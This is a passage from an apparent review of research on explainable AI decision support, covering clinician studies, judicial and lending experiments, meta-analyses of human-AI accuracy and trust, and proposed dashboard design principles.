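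The information about earlier clinicians is similarly hard to judge. One physician was inclined to stop fluids and give diuretics, saw that "pretty much nobody did that", and looked for another way to avoid fluid overload. Knowing what colleagues did can expose an odd decision, but it can also discourage a correct but uncommon one. These colleagues all worked at one academic medical centre in the northeastern United States.

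### The evidence that physicians wanted most

In complex cases, the physicians most wanted concrete statistics about real patients, which one of them called "true data". They especially liked comparisons of how patients had done on different treatments. One physician chose diuretics partly because similar patients who took them appeared to have a lower risk of death.

This is probably the most misleading of the eight kinds of information, because doctors don't assign treatments at random. Suppose 50 of the 100 similar patients received vasopressors and 15 of them died, while 5 of the other 50 died. The display would show a 30% risk with the drug and 10% without it. But doctors give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low. The first group may therefore have been sicker in ways the model's matching missed, and the drug could look harmful even if it saved lives in that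 group.

Something like this may have happened in the study. For two of the four patients, the displays suggested giving neither fluids nor vasopressors, and many physicians disagreed. One reasoned that one patient's kidneys were failing because of liver disease and that she needed a higher blood pressure. The physicians knew enough to reject an implausible result, but they would find it much harder to reject a plausible one that was wrong for the same reason.

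### When physicians found the information useful

Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians had little use for AI advice on decisions that guidelines already settled. When physicians first suspect sepsis, they give fluids and antibiotics quickly, and at that point they wanted the AI only to confirm that they were following the guidelines. They were more interested in help with decisions on which experts differ, and one experienced clinician called their own unit "an evidence-free zone". These decisions include how much fluid to give and when to withdraw treatment from a recovering patient.

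Timing mattered too. Several physicians wanted to form their own impression before seeing any AI description of the patient. One would ignore an unusual heart rate at first and think harder about it only if the patient didn't improve. The prediction also had to match what the physician was trying to achieve. Some found the predicted risk of death useful, while another was mostly focused on getting patients off vasopressors.

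If a dashboard shows alternatives only on request, physicians who think a case is easy won't open them. The researchers had picked these four patients because they were complicated, yet many physicians saw them as straightforward. Some reconsidered when they were shown, without asking, what other clinicians had done.

The physicians also most wanted the AI's help with unusual patients, where it had the least to offer. Such patients have few close matches, and the displays gave no result for a plan that fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received. One physician thought an interactive display could have been the most useful of all, but complained that it never really gave an answer.

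### More confidence about kidney patients and pregnancies

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* tested AICare, a working dashboard with many of the features clinicians say they want. It plots a patient's risk across visits, lists the factors behind the latest estimate, and lets the user select a factor to see its history on the same chart. A language model adds a written summary, and another view compares the patient with others.

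The 16 participants included physicians, nurses and medical students. Thirteen estimated the risk that patients with kidney failure would die within a year, and three estimated the risk of premature birth. Each judged five patients with AICare and five from plain records, and about half used AICare first. Participants rated the work as significantly less demanding with AICare. Their confidence also rose significantly, but the researchers compared accuracy for only eight of them, all from one kidney department.

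| | Plain records | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, all 16 clinicians (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| Correct, all 8 in the accuracy test | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Correct, 5 seniors | 14 of 25 (56.0%) | 20 of 25 (80.0%) |
| Correct, 3 juniors | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 9 of 15 (60.0%) |

None of the changes in accuracy was significant, and the juniors' decline amounts to two patients, so the results don't establish that AICare helps seniors and harms juniors. It is also unclear who these juniors were. Elsewhere the paper defines juniors as having five years of experience or less, but its list of participants shows only one such person in that department.

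The screen recordings are better evidence that seniors used the dashboard differently. Seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors did, and moved between the patient's history and current status about four times as often. The researchers describe the seniors as testing the model's logic and the juniors as using it to organise their own analysis. However, this comparison also included only three juniors, and moving a mouse over a curve does not prove that someone is thinking critically.

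Some clinicians in the interviews used the display to judge for themselves. One said that the model's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had broadened her thinking, because she normally looked at other blood tests. Another noticed that the written summary had flagged a digestive disease although the recorded value for it was zero. She could catch the error only because the display also showed the data.

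Other comments sound more like reassurance. A chief physician used AICare to check whether her reasoning agreed with the data. If she and the model were both wrong, that check would have made her more confident in a mistake. The case set deliberately included some wrong predictions, so the researchers could have counted how often clinicians accepted them, but they did not report this. Without that count, nobody can tell whether AICare informed its users or persuaded them, or whether the confidence it gave them was justified.

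### Clear direction under overload

Clinicians in intensive care often already have too much to read. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024. They showed the clinicians a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's existing warning system.

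Half of the participants raised cognitive overload or the need for safety checks. A junior nurse wanted something that could sort through the information and "facilitate a clear direction", which sounds like a request for a recommendation.

A senior doctor said he would trust such a system to tell him which patients to see first, but not which drugs to give or at what dose. Twelve of the 14 described the alert and its explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found a similar limit at a Danish online clinic. Clinicians there liked seeing the evidence for and against a prediction, and how uncertain it was, but they trusted the model only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview.

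A dashboard could therefore direct attention to a patient while leaving the choice of treatment to clinicians. The nurse would see "review this patient next: breathing rate has risen for three hours", and could read the remaining details at the bedside. This takes little time, and a wrong alert leads to a wasted visit rather than a wrong drug. There is still some risk, because patients further down the list have to wait.

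Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two explanations of the same prediction that named different factors. For one patient, the first explanation identified the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, and the second missed it. The discrepancy didn't worry the clinicians much. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if its explanation wasn't great, because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong.

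Her attitude makes sense if the warning is correct, and in this study it always was, because the researchers chose only accurate predictions. On a real ward, a poor explanation may be the first sign that an alert is false, and staff who have learned to overlook poor explanations would miss it. Participants said too many false alarms would destroy their trust, but that would take a while.

One junior doctor worried that clinicians could use AI outputs as bargaining chips with each other, because colleagues will trust data in black and white over someone's gut feeling. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient might lose the argument to a colleague who cites a reassuring score, even if she wouldn't have believed the score herself. Experiments in which each person decides alone can't detect this effect.

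### Reading the X-ray first

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand. The radiologists used AI every day, and each had four years' experience of using it for chest X-rays. Several said they had settled on the same routine, in which they look at the original X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI, and then go back to the X-ray to compare.

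They wanted displays that support this routine, such as a heat map they can switch on and off over the original image, with each marked region labelled by abnormality. They also asked for the system's confidence in each finding and information on which findings it handles badly. They objected to clutter and separate heat maps for trivial findings. An AI expert pointed out that one extra click per task adds up to a hundred clicks when a doctor does the task a hundred times.

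The routine resembles the decide-first design in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists almost never changed their answers after seeing the AI's. The Thai radiologists say they are more responsive and look again at a spot if the AI marks something they hadn't noticed there. But one said that if the AI marks the same area that concerns her, "then we're done". This saves time, but a patient can have a second abnormality that neither she nor the AI has found. The eye-tracking study of mammography described earlier suggests this danger is serious, since readers caught far fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them.

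Most interview participants thought that too little trust in AI was a more common problem than too much. But one radiologist said that new graduates were more likely to accept AI outputs without question, and another said that some doctors accept a wrong answer because they are afraid to disagree with the system. These are impressions of colleagues rather than measurements. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong also did not show participants a common interface or set of cases, so each person was talking about whatever system they knew.

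### Child welfare, courts and lending

Professionals outside medicine also have to combine a risk score with facts the model lacks. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child-welfare screeners in the United States, who decide whether a report about a child needs investigation. The screeners had trouble trusting the model, didn't know what to do when they disagreed with it, and were uneasy about reducing a family's situation to one number. The team tried four types of explanation and found that a list of how much each factor contributed to the score was the most useful. They then tested the tool with 12 non-experts and 13 experts.

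This differs from the Norwegian case, where nobody seemed to need a technical explanation, perhaps because the two groups work from different information. Screeners work from records of earlier reports and family circumstances, so they can check a list of factors against a file. A clinician watching an infant works from movements that she can hardly put into words, so a list of factors would be no use to her. Either display would probably fail if copied into the other office.

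Sibyl's model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, not whether the child is in danger. An agency's close monitoring of a family may itself make removal more likely. The factor list can show that past contact with the agency raised the score, but the screener has to realise that this may reflect the agency's behaviour as much as the family's.

Randomised experiments with working professionals are rare in this field, but *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports one with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who set release conditions for people awaiting trial. The judge received a risk assessment in a randomly chosen subset of cases. Early data showed that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis by some of the same researchers,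 *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), found that the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail.

The judge may have had good reasons to disregard the score, or may have already known the information in it. Either way, a display that professionals can ignore without consequence may change very little, even if it performs well in a laboratory.

The evidence on lending comes from the public. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict whether loan applicants would repay, and ran a parallel experiment with predictions about defendants awaiting trial. Some participants saw an explanation of the risk score, and others learned the outcome after each case. In every version, participants failed to judge how accurate they or the model were, did not rely on the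 model more when it performed better, and responded to the score in biased ways. Loan officers might do better because they know more about lending, but the experiment provides no evidence that they would.

### Learning whether a decision was right

The advice that seems to apply best across settings is to let professionals compare the AI's output with their own assessment, using the material they already base that assessment on. This might be five seconds of video, a mark on an X-ray that they can turn on and off, or a list of facts from a case file. Developers have to learn which material to show by watching people work, since the Norwegian clinicians could not say in advance what they needed.

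It is much less clear that professionals will learn from experience how far to trust a system. Eleven of Rahman and colleagues' 14 participants expected their trust to adjust as they used the system repeatedly and reflected on how patients fared. The Thai radiologists said their trust had adjusted this way, because they had learned where their systems tended to go wrong. But a trained eye can spot the errors they mentioned at once, such as a nipple shadow or a heart-monitor lead that the AI had marked as an abnormality. They would not have learned in the same way about cancers that both they and the AI had missed.

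In other settings, professionals learn late or never whether a prediction was right. The Norwegian clinicians may wait more than a year to learn whether an infant has cerebral palsy, and AICare's users would wait just as long to learn whether a kidney patient survived. In intensive care, the patient's response comes within hours but is ambiguous. If a physician treats the invented patient because of a 60% estimate and the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked or the patient may never have had the condition.

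Judges and lenders have an even harder time, because their decisions determine which mistakes they can see. A lender finds out when a borrower defaults, but not when someone she turned down would have repaid. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court. A judge or lender who follows an overly pessimistic model will see few failures and may conclude that the model is excellent.

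Some of the missing feedback is fairly easy to supply. A hospital could record each clinician's own assessment next to the AI's, and show both again once the diagnosis is known. The Danish clinicians asked for ongoing evaluation results of roughly this kind. The button that the Thai radiologists wanted for reporting AI errors would be less informative, since it records only the errors that radiologists notice. Where the decision itself prevents anyone from seeing whether it was wrong, an institution can withhold the score in a random selection of cases, as the Dane County researchers did, and compare the results with and without it. This can show the court whether the score is helping a judge, but not whether she was right about a particular defendant.

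## What reviews of many studies find on understanding, trust and accuracy

A clinician can understand an explanation, trust the system more because of it, and still make no better decisions. Single experiments rarely measure all three outcomes. Reviews of many studies give a better idea of how often explanations lead to each outcome and how often researchers measured it.

### How researchers measure understanding

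*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, all with real models rather than simulated ones. Researchers measured understanding in 33 of the studies, more often than any other outcome. The review distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding the model. A physician understands the explanation if she can read from a chart that lactate added 28 points to the invented patient's estimate, but to understand the model she also has to work out what it would do with other patients. In one of the reviewed studies, most experts could pick out the major and minor factors on the screen, but they did not come to understand the model from the display.

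One way to test whether people understand the model is to hide its output and ask them to predict it. The physician might see a new patient with low blood pressure and normal lactate, and predict whether the estimate will be above 50%. Her score needs to be compared with the scores of a group that saw no explanations, because she and the model both associate certain readings with high risk. If physicians can predict 80% of the outputs from medical knowledge alone, a score of 82% with explanations shows that they learned almost nothing from the explanations. The most useful test cases are those where the model's output differs from what medical knowledge would suggest, such as the patient whose seizure raised her lactate.

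In another test, researchers show people a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and ask which ones they doubt. This is closer to what a clinician has to do at work. But someone who doubts every output will catch every error, so researchers also have to count how many correct outputs each person doubts.

Asking users to rate their own understanding takes much less effort than testing it. Users of CORONET, a tool in emergency medicine, rated whether they understood when and why it might give a wrong recommendation. A person can say they understand this without being able to name one such case.

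Of the 33 studies, 17 relied on self-ratings alone, and only two used questionnaires to test how users thought the model worked. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues find this surprising, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand. Many of the ophthalmologists in Ud Din and colleagues' imaging review overestimated their understanding. Too few studies have tested understanding to show how much people usually overestimate it. Self-ratings can still be of some use, since Barbu and colleagues' five participants gave higher ratings to the tool with which they also answered more questions correctly.

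*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study by Naiseh and colleagues of how 41 physicians and pharmacists responded to a system that supports chemotherapy prescribing. Participants found explanations that used similar cases or counterfactuals easier to understand than other kinds. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.

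### Ten studies of clinicians' trust

Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust.

| Effect on trust | Participants | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 295 physicians in Taiwan | Survey on trust and intention to use AI |
| Raised | 86 radiographers | Survey |
| Raised | Pathology professionals (groups of 6 and 25) | 70% agreed that explanations increased their trust |
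| Raised | 10 physicians | Survey about brain tumour images |
| Raised | Clinicians, number not reported | Their own accounts |
| Varied | 24 physicians and pharmacists | Interviews and design sessions |
| Varied | 41 physicians and pharmacists | Ratings and interviews |
| None | 223 physicians | Ratings of advice on X-rays |
| None | 13 radiologists | Confidence as a stand-in for trust |
| No conclusion | 2 physicians | Ratings of three systems |

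The review concludes that most of the studies found an increase in trust, but this is true only if the two studies with mixed results are counted as increases. Explanations raised trust most when they were clear, concise and relevant to clinical practice, while complex or contradictory ones could lower it. This is plausible, but every study had at least a moderate risk of bias. The largest positive study found that physicians who saw the AI's results as more explainable were more inclined to trust it, but physicians who already liked AI may have rated its results as easier to understand.

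In the study with 24 participants, also by Naiseh's team, some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complex or irrelevant. Others looked to the explanations to confirm what they already thought. Clinicians who do either are unlikely to find an error, regardless of how much trust they report.

The right amount of trust depends on the system, so a rise in trust isn't always an improvement. A rise from three to four on a five-point scale would be welcome for a model that is right 95% of the time, but dangerous for the commercial sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases. Some good explanations should lower trust, as when medical experts saw that a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective. None of the ten studies examined how much trust would have been appropriate.

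Gaube and colleagues' study of 223 physicians shows that accuracy can improve without a change in trust. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the AI's advice came with annotations on the image (p = 0.042). Radiologists did not benefit significantly. The annotations had no meaningful effect on either group's confidence in their diagnoses, so a study that measured only attitudes would have missed the benefit. However, the paper's title attributes the benefit to "correct" advice, so the result doesn't show that annotations helped anyone reject wrong advice.

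### What healthcare studies count as success

About 30 of the 82 studies in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review measured trust, and 20 of them used questions with a fixed set of answers. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define trust as perceived confidence in a system's competence. Asking clinicians about that confidence can show whether they trust the system, but researchers need to know how well the system actually performs to judge whether clinicians should trust it. The review includes a mention of one study, on detecting anxiety from speech, that tracked both people's trust and whether the AI's predictions were correct.

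Only two of the 82 studies measured reliance, but the review uses "reliance" to mean willingness to hand control to the machine. It puts studies that measured changes in people's decisions under "explanation power", which it defines as an explanation's capacity to make the user accept the prediction. Six studies measured how much people changed their answers after seeing an explanation, and four measured how much they agreed with the system or changed their view of its output. Like the weight of advice, these measures don't show whether people should have changed their answers.

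Another common measure, considered in 25 studies, is whether an explanation contains the information users expect. Some of the studies linked this to greater trust and confidence. The measure has a similar weakness because, as with the chief physician who checked her reasoning against AICare, an explanation that matches users' expectations can reassure them even when they are wrong.

Only 23 of the 82 studies checked users' decisions against correct answers. Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 evaluations and found a similar emphasis on small clinician studies. Explanations generally raised trust and diagnostic confidence, but they often increased mental effort and did not match how clinicians reason.

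### Accuracy in 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments used different tasks and scales, the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*:

g = (average performance with AI − average performance in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

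The full formula adds a correction for small samples. If physicians average 70% correct without AI and 76.4% with it, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, *g* is 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. This allowed a comparison of people using the AI with people alone, and with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

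| Results pooled | Number | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| AI gave no explanation | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |
| AI was better alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |

AI support improved people's performance, but on average a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

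Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments in the analysis, people used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying bird photographs, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the idea that a physician needs some knowledge of her own before a dashboard can help her catch the AI's errors.

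Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations. The averages give reason to doubt that adding just any explanation will improve decisions, but they can't show that every explanation is useless. Experiments with explanations may have used harder tasks or different participants than experiments without them. An average near zero can also hide opposite effects, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Nearly all the variation in the results (97.7% for the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone) reflected differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular dashboard.

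### A 2026 analysis of generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

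This time, people improved more over working alone when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the best evidence for explanations in any of these reviews, but the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Performance also included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so the association does not necessarily mean that people judged cases better.

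A language model may give better answers when it explains them, as GPT-4 did in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. That could produce the association even if no one learned to recognise errors.

AI agents also did most of the work in this analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had another AI model check further samples. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. These checks are reassuring, but the samples were small and two AI models can make the same mistake.

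### Comparing AI with and without an explanation

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare people who see only the AI's prediction with people who see the same prediction and an explanation. Suppose physicians get 70% of cases right alone, 78% with a prediction, and 79% with a prediction and an explanation. A study without the prediction-only group would show a gain of nine percentage points, although the explanation added only one.

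Neither analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues required studies to include that middle group. Many healthcare studies lack it, including the evaluations of AICare and of Chanda and colleagues' linked sources. The table lists studies that either included that group or had the same people use both displays.

| Participants | Explanation | What it added to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,626 crowd workers (Bansal and colleagues) | Highlights or written arguments | No significant gain in accuracy |
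| 623 members of the public (Xu and colleagues) | Written reasons | 4.8 points when the AI was right, −6.5 when it was wrong |
| 457 clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | Image explanations | Did not offset the harm from biased predictions |
| 223 physicians (Gaube and colleagues) | Annotated X-rays | Higher accuracy for non-radiologists only |
| 41 physicians and pharmacists (Naiseh and colleagues) | Four types | More acceptance, no better at spotting errors |
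| 35 neurosurgeons | Heat maps | 0.8 points, not significant |
| 8 clinicians (He and colleagues) | Feature scores | Slightly smaller dosing errors, not significant |
| 6 radiologists in Milan | Heat maps | Followed 17.8% of altered advice instead of 36.1% |

Only the Milan study found a large drop in how often people accepted wrong answers, and practice may explain part of that drop. Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews are weaker evidence in the same direction. The other results range from no clear benefit to greater acceptance of wrong answers.

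Expertise may explain some of the differences. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe a study in which the most experienced clinicians gained more from AI with explanations than from AI alone. The least experienced had the largest drop in performance when they were given explanations. But other studies in their review found different patterns, including no difference between experience levels.

### Small samples and chosen errors

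Of the 41 purely quantitative studies in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. An experiment that splits 16 people into two equal groups has only about a 15% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. An 80% chance requires about 64 people in each group. A small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and one that finds a significant effect probably overestimates its size. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of this problem in both of their analyses, in comparisons with people working alone. In the 2026 analysis, smaller experiments reported larger gains.

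Researchers often choose how frequently the AI is wrong, by simulating its answers or selecting the cases. In the 2024 analysis, 65 of the 370 results came from simulated AI. The error rate they choose can reverse a conclusion about overall accuracy. For example, the written reasons in Xu and colleagues' study would probably do more harm than good with an AI that was wrong half the time. People may also behave differently when errors are rare, since a clinician who hasn't seen a mistake for weeks has little reason to look for one.

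Most experiments also use written cases or stored images, so participants can't examine the patient or call a colleague, and their mistakes don't harm anyone. The emergency department study of heat maps is one of the few that measured decisions in live care.

### First use and repeated use

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues note that most of the healthcare studies tested a prototype at a single point in time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

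Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of assistance into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change when someone first uses the system. The habituation effect is the further change for someone who has used it on every earlier case. Suppose an explanation initially raises accuracy by four points because physicians read it carefully, but they later start skimming it, which lowers accuracy by five points. The total effect is a loss of one point, but a single-session experiment would show a gain of four.

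A longer trial can also miss this. If a hospital randomly shows the AI's output for half of each physician's patients, she has still been using the AI when she makes decisions about the other half. She may have become less careful or learned something from it, so those decisions may not show how she would work if she had never used it. The Dane County trial randomised cases in this way. Its researchers found no evidence that one case affected the next, but acknowledged that their test might have missed such an effect.

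Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some decision-makers AI assistance throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at different times. Comparing people who have just lost the assistance with people who never had it would also show whether using it had weakened or improved the users' own skills. A hospital could study explanations the same way by showing everyone the AI's prediction and varying only who sees the explanation, and when.

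## Published design principles and legal requirements

Developers building a dashboard now can't wait for long trials of this kind. Several groups have published advice for them, based mostly on interviews, design sessions and expert opinion. Very little of it comes with a test of whether it helps users tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Where the advice comes from

In *Explainable recommendation* (2021), Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues derived five principles from watching clinicians misuse explanations. (This is the 24-person study in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review of trust.) Sixteen doctors and pharmacists from UK cancer departments used a mock-up that recommended confirming or rejecting a prescription. Each thought aloud while working through ten cases, some with wrong recommendations. Some participants skipped explanations or read them only for confirmation, some overestimated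 how well they understood the AI, and some lost interest because the explanations had begun to look alike.

Eight other doctors then sketched better displays in two online sessions. From both stages, the researchers concluded that designers should get users to engage with explanations, disrupt their habits, guide their attention, add "friction" (steps that slow them down) and train them. The doctors' sketches often conflicted with these recommendations, since many of their ideas were meant to save time. Naiseh and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of their proposals still need testing.

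Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues tested a display and then redesigned it in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (2023). Their model predicts a patient's next diagnoses from the codes recorded at earlier hospital visits. Forty-one health workers, mostly nurses, estimated two patients' chances of a heart attack before and after seeing the AI's prediction. The prediction came with an explanation for only one of the patients. The median weight of advice, the share of the gap between their first estimate and the AI's answer that participants closed, was 0.33 with the explanation and 0.12 without it. The researchers counted the AI's answer as 100%, so at those medians a nurse whose first guess was 40% would have moved to about 60% with the explanation and 47% without it.

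The AI was right about every patient, so the study can't show whether the explanation would have shifted people's estimates just as far towards a wrong answer. Participants' stated trust didn't differ significantly between the two displays. Many complained that the explanation had too much information and confusing codes, yet it shifted their estimates. Panigutti and colleagues see this as a possible sign of automation bias.

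In the viewpoint article *AI Triage in Primary Care*, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) discuss software that sorts patients' requests to general practitioners by urgency. They report no experiment of their own. They write that explanations should support "calibrated trust not persuasion". They want the display to show a short list of the main reasons for treating a case as urgent, an uncertainty band, a prompt about overriding the AI in risky borderline cases, and advice on what the patient should do if symptoms get worse. They also want near-identical patients to get consistent explanations. They cite a review of 22 triage studies, none of which used real patient data from routine general practice.

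General guidelines for AI interfaces are even broader. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, recommend that systems tell users when a prediction is uncertain or based on incomplete data, and let them challenge or override it. They present these as guiding principles and don't test them.

This lack of testing is partly due to how developers involve clinicians. *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2025) found 11 studies in which hospital staff helped to develop explainable decision support. Four consulted staff before designing the system, and two of those consulted only two people at that stage. Four other studies compared explanation techniques, but used surveys, interviews and focus groups, which collect opinions rather than decisions.

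### What to show first

Many clinicians, including the Slovenian health workers who found a full SHAP dashboard too complex, ask for a short list of reasons like Alamoudi and colleagues'. None of the experiments described here compared how often clinicians accepted wrong answers with a short list and with a long one.

Shortening the list of reasons with a percentage cut-off can hide the evidence against treatment. One doctor in Naiseh and colleagues' design sessions wanted to see only reasons with at least 15% influence. In the invented patient's SHAP scores, temperature accounts for 8 of the 56 total points for and against treatment, or 14%, so this cut-off would remove the only finding against treatment. Keeping the strongest finding on each side, whatever its size, would be safer.

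A list of reasons for urgency has a similar gap if the display shows it only when the AI recommends urgent care. When the AI wrongly recommends self-care, the GP most needs to see the worrying symptoms that the AI gave too little weight, but the display would leave them out.

Naiseh and colleagues also suggest showing the explanation before the recommendation, so that users are more likely to read it. This may not be enough. In Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, one-sided evidence did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even when the answer was hidden.

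Some of the suggested additions are persuasive rather than informative. One doctor wanted a label showing that a medical expert had validated the explanation, to "make people trust" it. The researchers suggest a message that several experts have used the explanation to judge the AI's recommendation, though they warn that users might then simply follow the recommendation. Neither message helps a physician assess a patient. Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study gives another reason for caution, because information about what earlier clinicians had done could discourage physicians from choosing an uncommon treatment. The doctors' other suggestions, such as dating each piece of evidence and flagging missing data, would give physicians information they can check.

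### What to leave for the user to open

Panigutti and colleagues responded to complaints about clutter with progressive disclosure, showing a little information at first and more on request. Their new home screen shows each patient's estimated risk of a heart attack on a card and highlights high-risk patients in yellow. The doctor can click for basic details about the patient, then for a one-sentence explanation, then for a timeline of the relevant diagnoses, and finally for the full history. Diagnosis codes appear only when the doctor points at an entry in that history.

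Ten members of the research team, none with a medical background, judged the new version easier to use than the old one. Nobody tested whether clinicians made better decisions with it. Several participants in the original study wanted to know how reliable the system was, but no step in the redesign shows how often the model is right.

Other studies suggest a limit to this approach. Clinicians in Rahdari and colleagues' study disliked information nested several layers deep, and physicians who think a case is easy have little reason to open anything. A dashboard can put the full history and a chart's underlying numbers one click away, since physicians who want them will look for them, but it should show any reason to doubt the estimate on the first screen, because physicians may not know they need it.

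Several doctors in Naiseh and colleagues' sessions wanted the software to adjust the amount of detail automatically, showing more for complex cases and less for simple ones. That would save reading time, but the software would have to identify which cases are complex. If it misclassified an unusual case as routine, it would give the shortest explanation when the physician needed a longer one. No experiment described here tested this kind of adaptation.

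### How to show contrary evidence and limits

Showing users the evidence for and against each option has the best experimental support of any proposal here, although that support comes mainly from members of the public judging house prices. The triage proposal doesn't include this, and neither do Naiseh and colleagues' five principles. Alamoudi and colleagues' list of reasons for urgency is closer to the one-sided explanation that Miller criticises.

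Uncertainty displays have mixed support. Zhao and Xu write that communicating a system's limits reduces the risk of over-reliance. Low confidence scores made users more cautious but did not significantly improve their accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment and Rezaeian and colleagues' breast cancer study. Alamoudi and colleagues want an uncertainty band, which could be a range such as "45% to 75%", but no experiment described here tested such a range on clinicians.

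There is only indirect evidence that warning users about a specific limit helps more than a general warning. In the sepsis study, a flag about a patient's old heart valve disease prompted most of the physicians who saw it to investigate, while Ventura and colleagues' general warning about altered photographs had only an inconsistent effect on trust calibration.

### How to slow users down and record disagreement

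Friction has been tested more than the other principles, with disappointing results. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, it reduced over-reliance but did not make people more accurate overall. Naiseh and colleagues propose a milder form, which warns users who spend very little time on an explanation, but they caution that users may resent the interference and reject the explanations. Reading time is also a crude measure, since an experienced physician may need only two seconds to spot the lactate value.

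Alamoudi and colleagues don't explain how their override prompt would work. It might require the GP to confirm or change the AI's answer before moving on. No experiment described here tested this prompt, or the similar suggestion by Fogliato and colleagues that radiologists should give reasons for rejecting an answer the AI rates as confident. A prompt could ask for a brief reason in every serious case, whether the physician accepts or rejects the AI's answer, so that agreeing isn't quicker.

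The hospital's own record should also include cases where users agreed with the system. Zhao and Xu want users to be able to challenge a decision, but a log of challenges would leave out those cases, as would the error button that the Thai radiologists wanted.

Naiseh and colleagues' fifth principle is training. They cite a 2019 study by Cai and colleagues as evidence that training clinicians to use an AI tool reduced their errors. A short lesson may do much less, as in Ventura and colleagues' experiment.

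### A screen for the invented patient

The screen below uses the proposals that have at least some experimental support, plus a few untested ones that seem unlikely to do harm. The example assumes the hospital's records include the patient's seizure, although the model doesn't use it.

| Part of the screen | What the physician sees |
|---|---|
| Estimate | "Estimated risk 60%, compared with an average of 20%. Of the last 400 patients with estimates near 60%, 236 had the condition." |
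| Findings that raise it | "Lactate 4.0 mmol/L (high). Blood pressure low." |
| Findings that lower it | "Temperature normal." |
| Limit | "The record lists a seizure today. The model does not use seizures, which can also raise lactate." |
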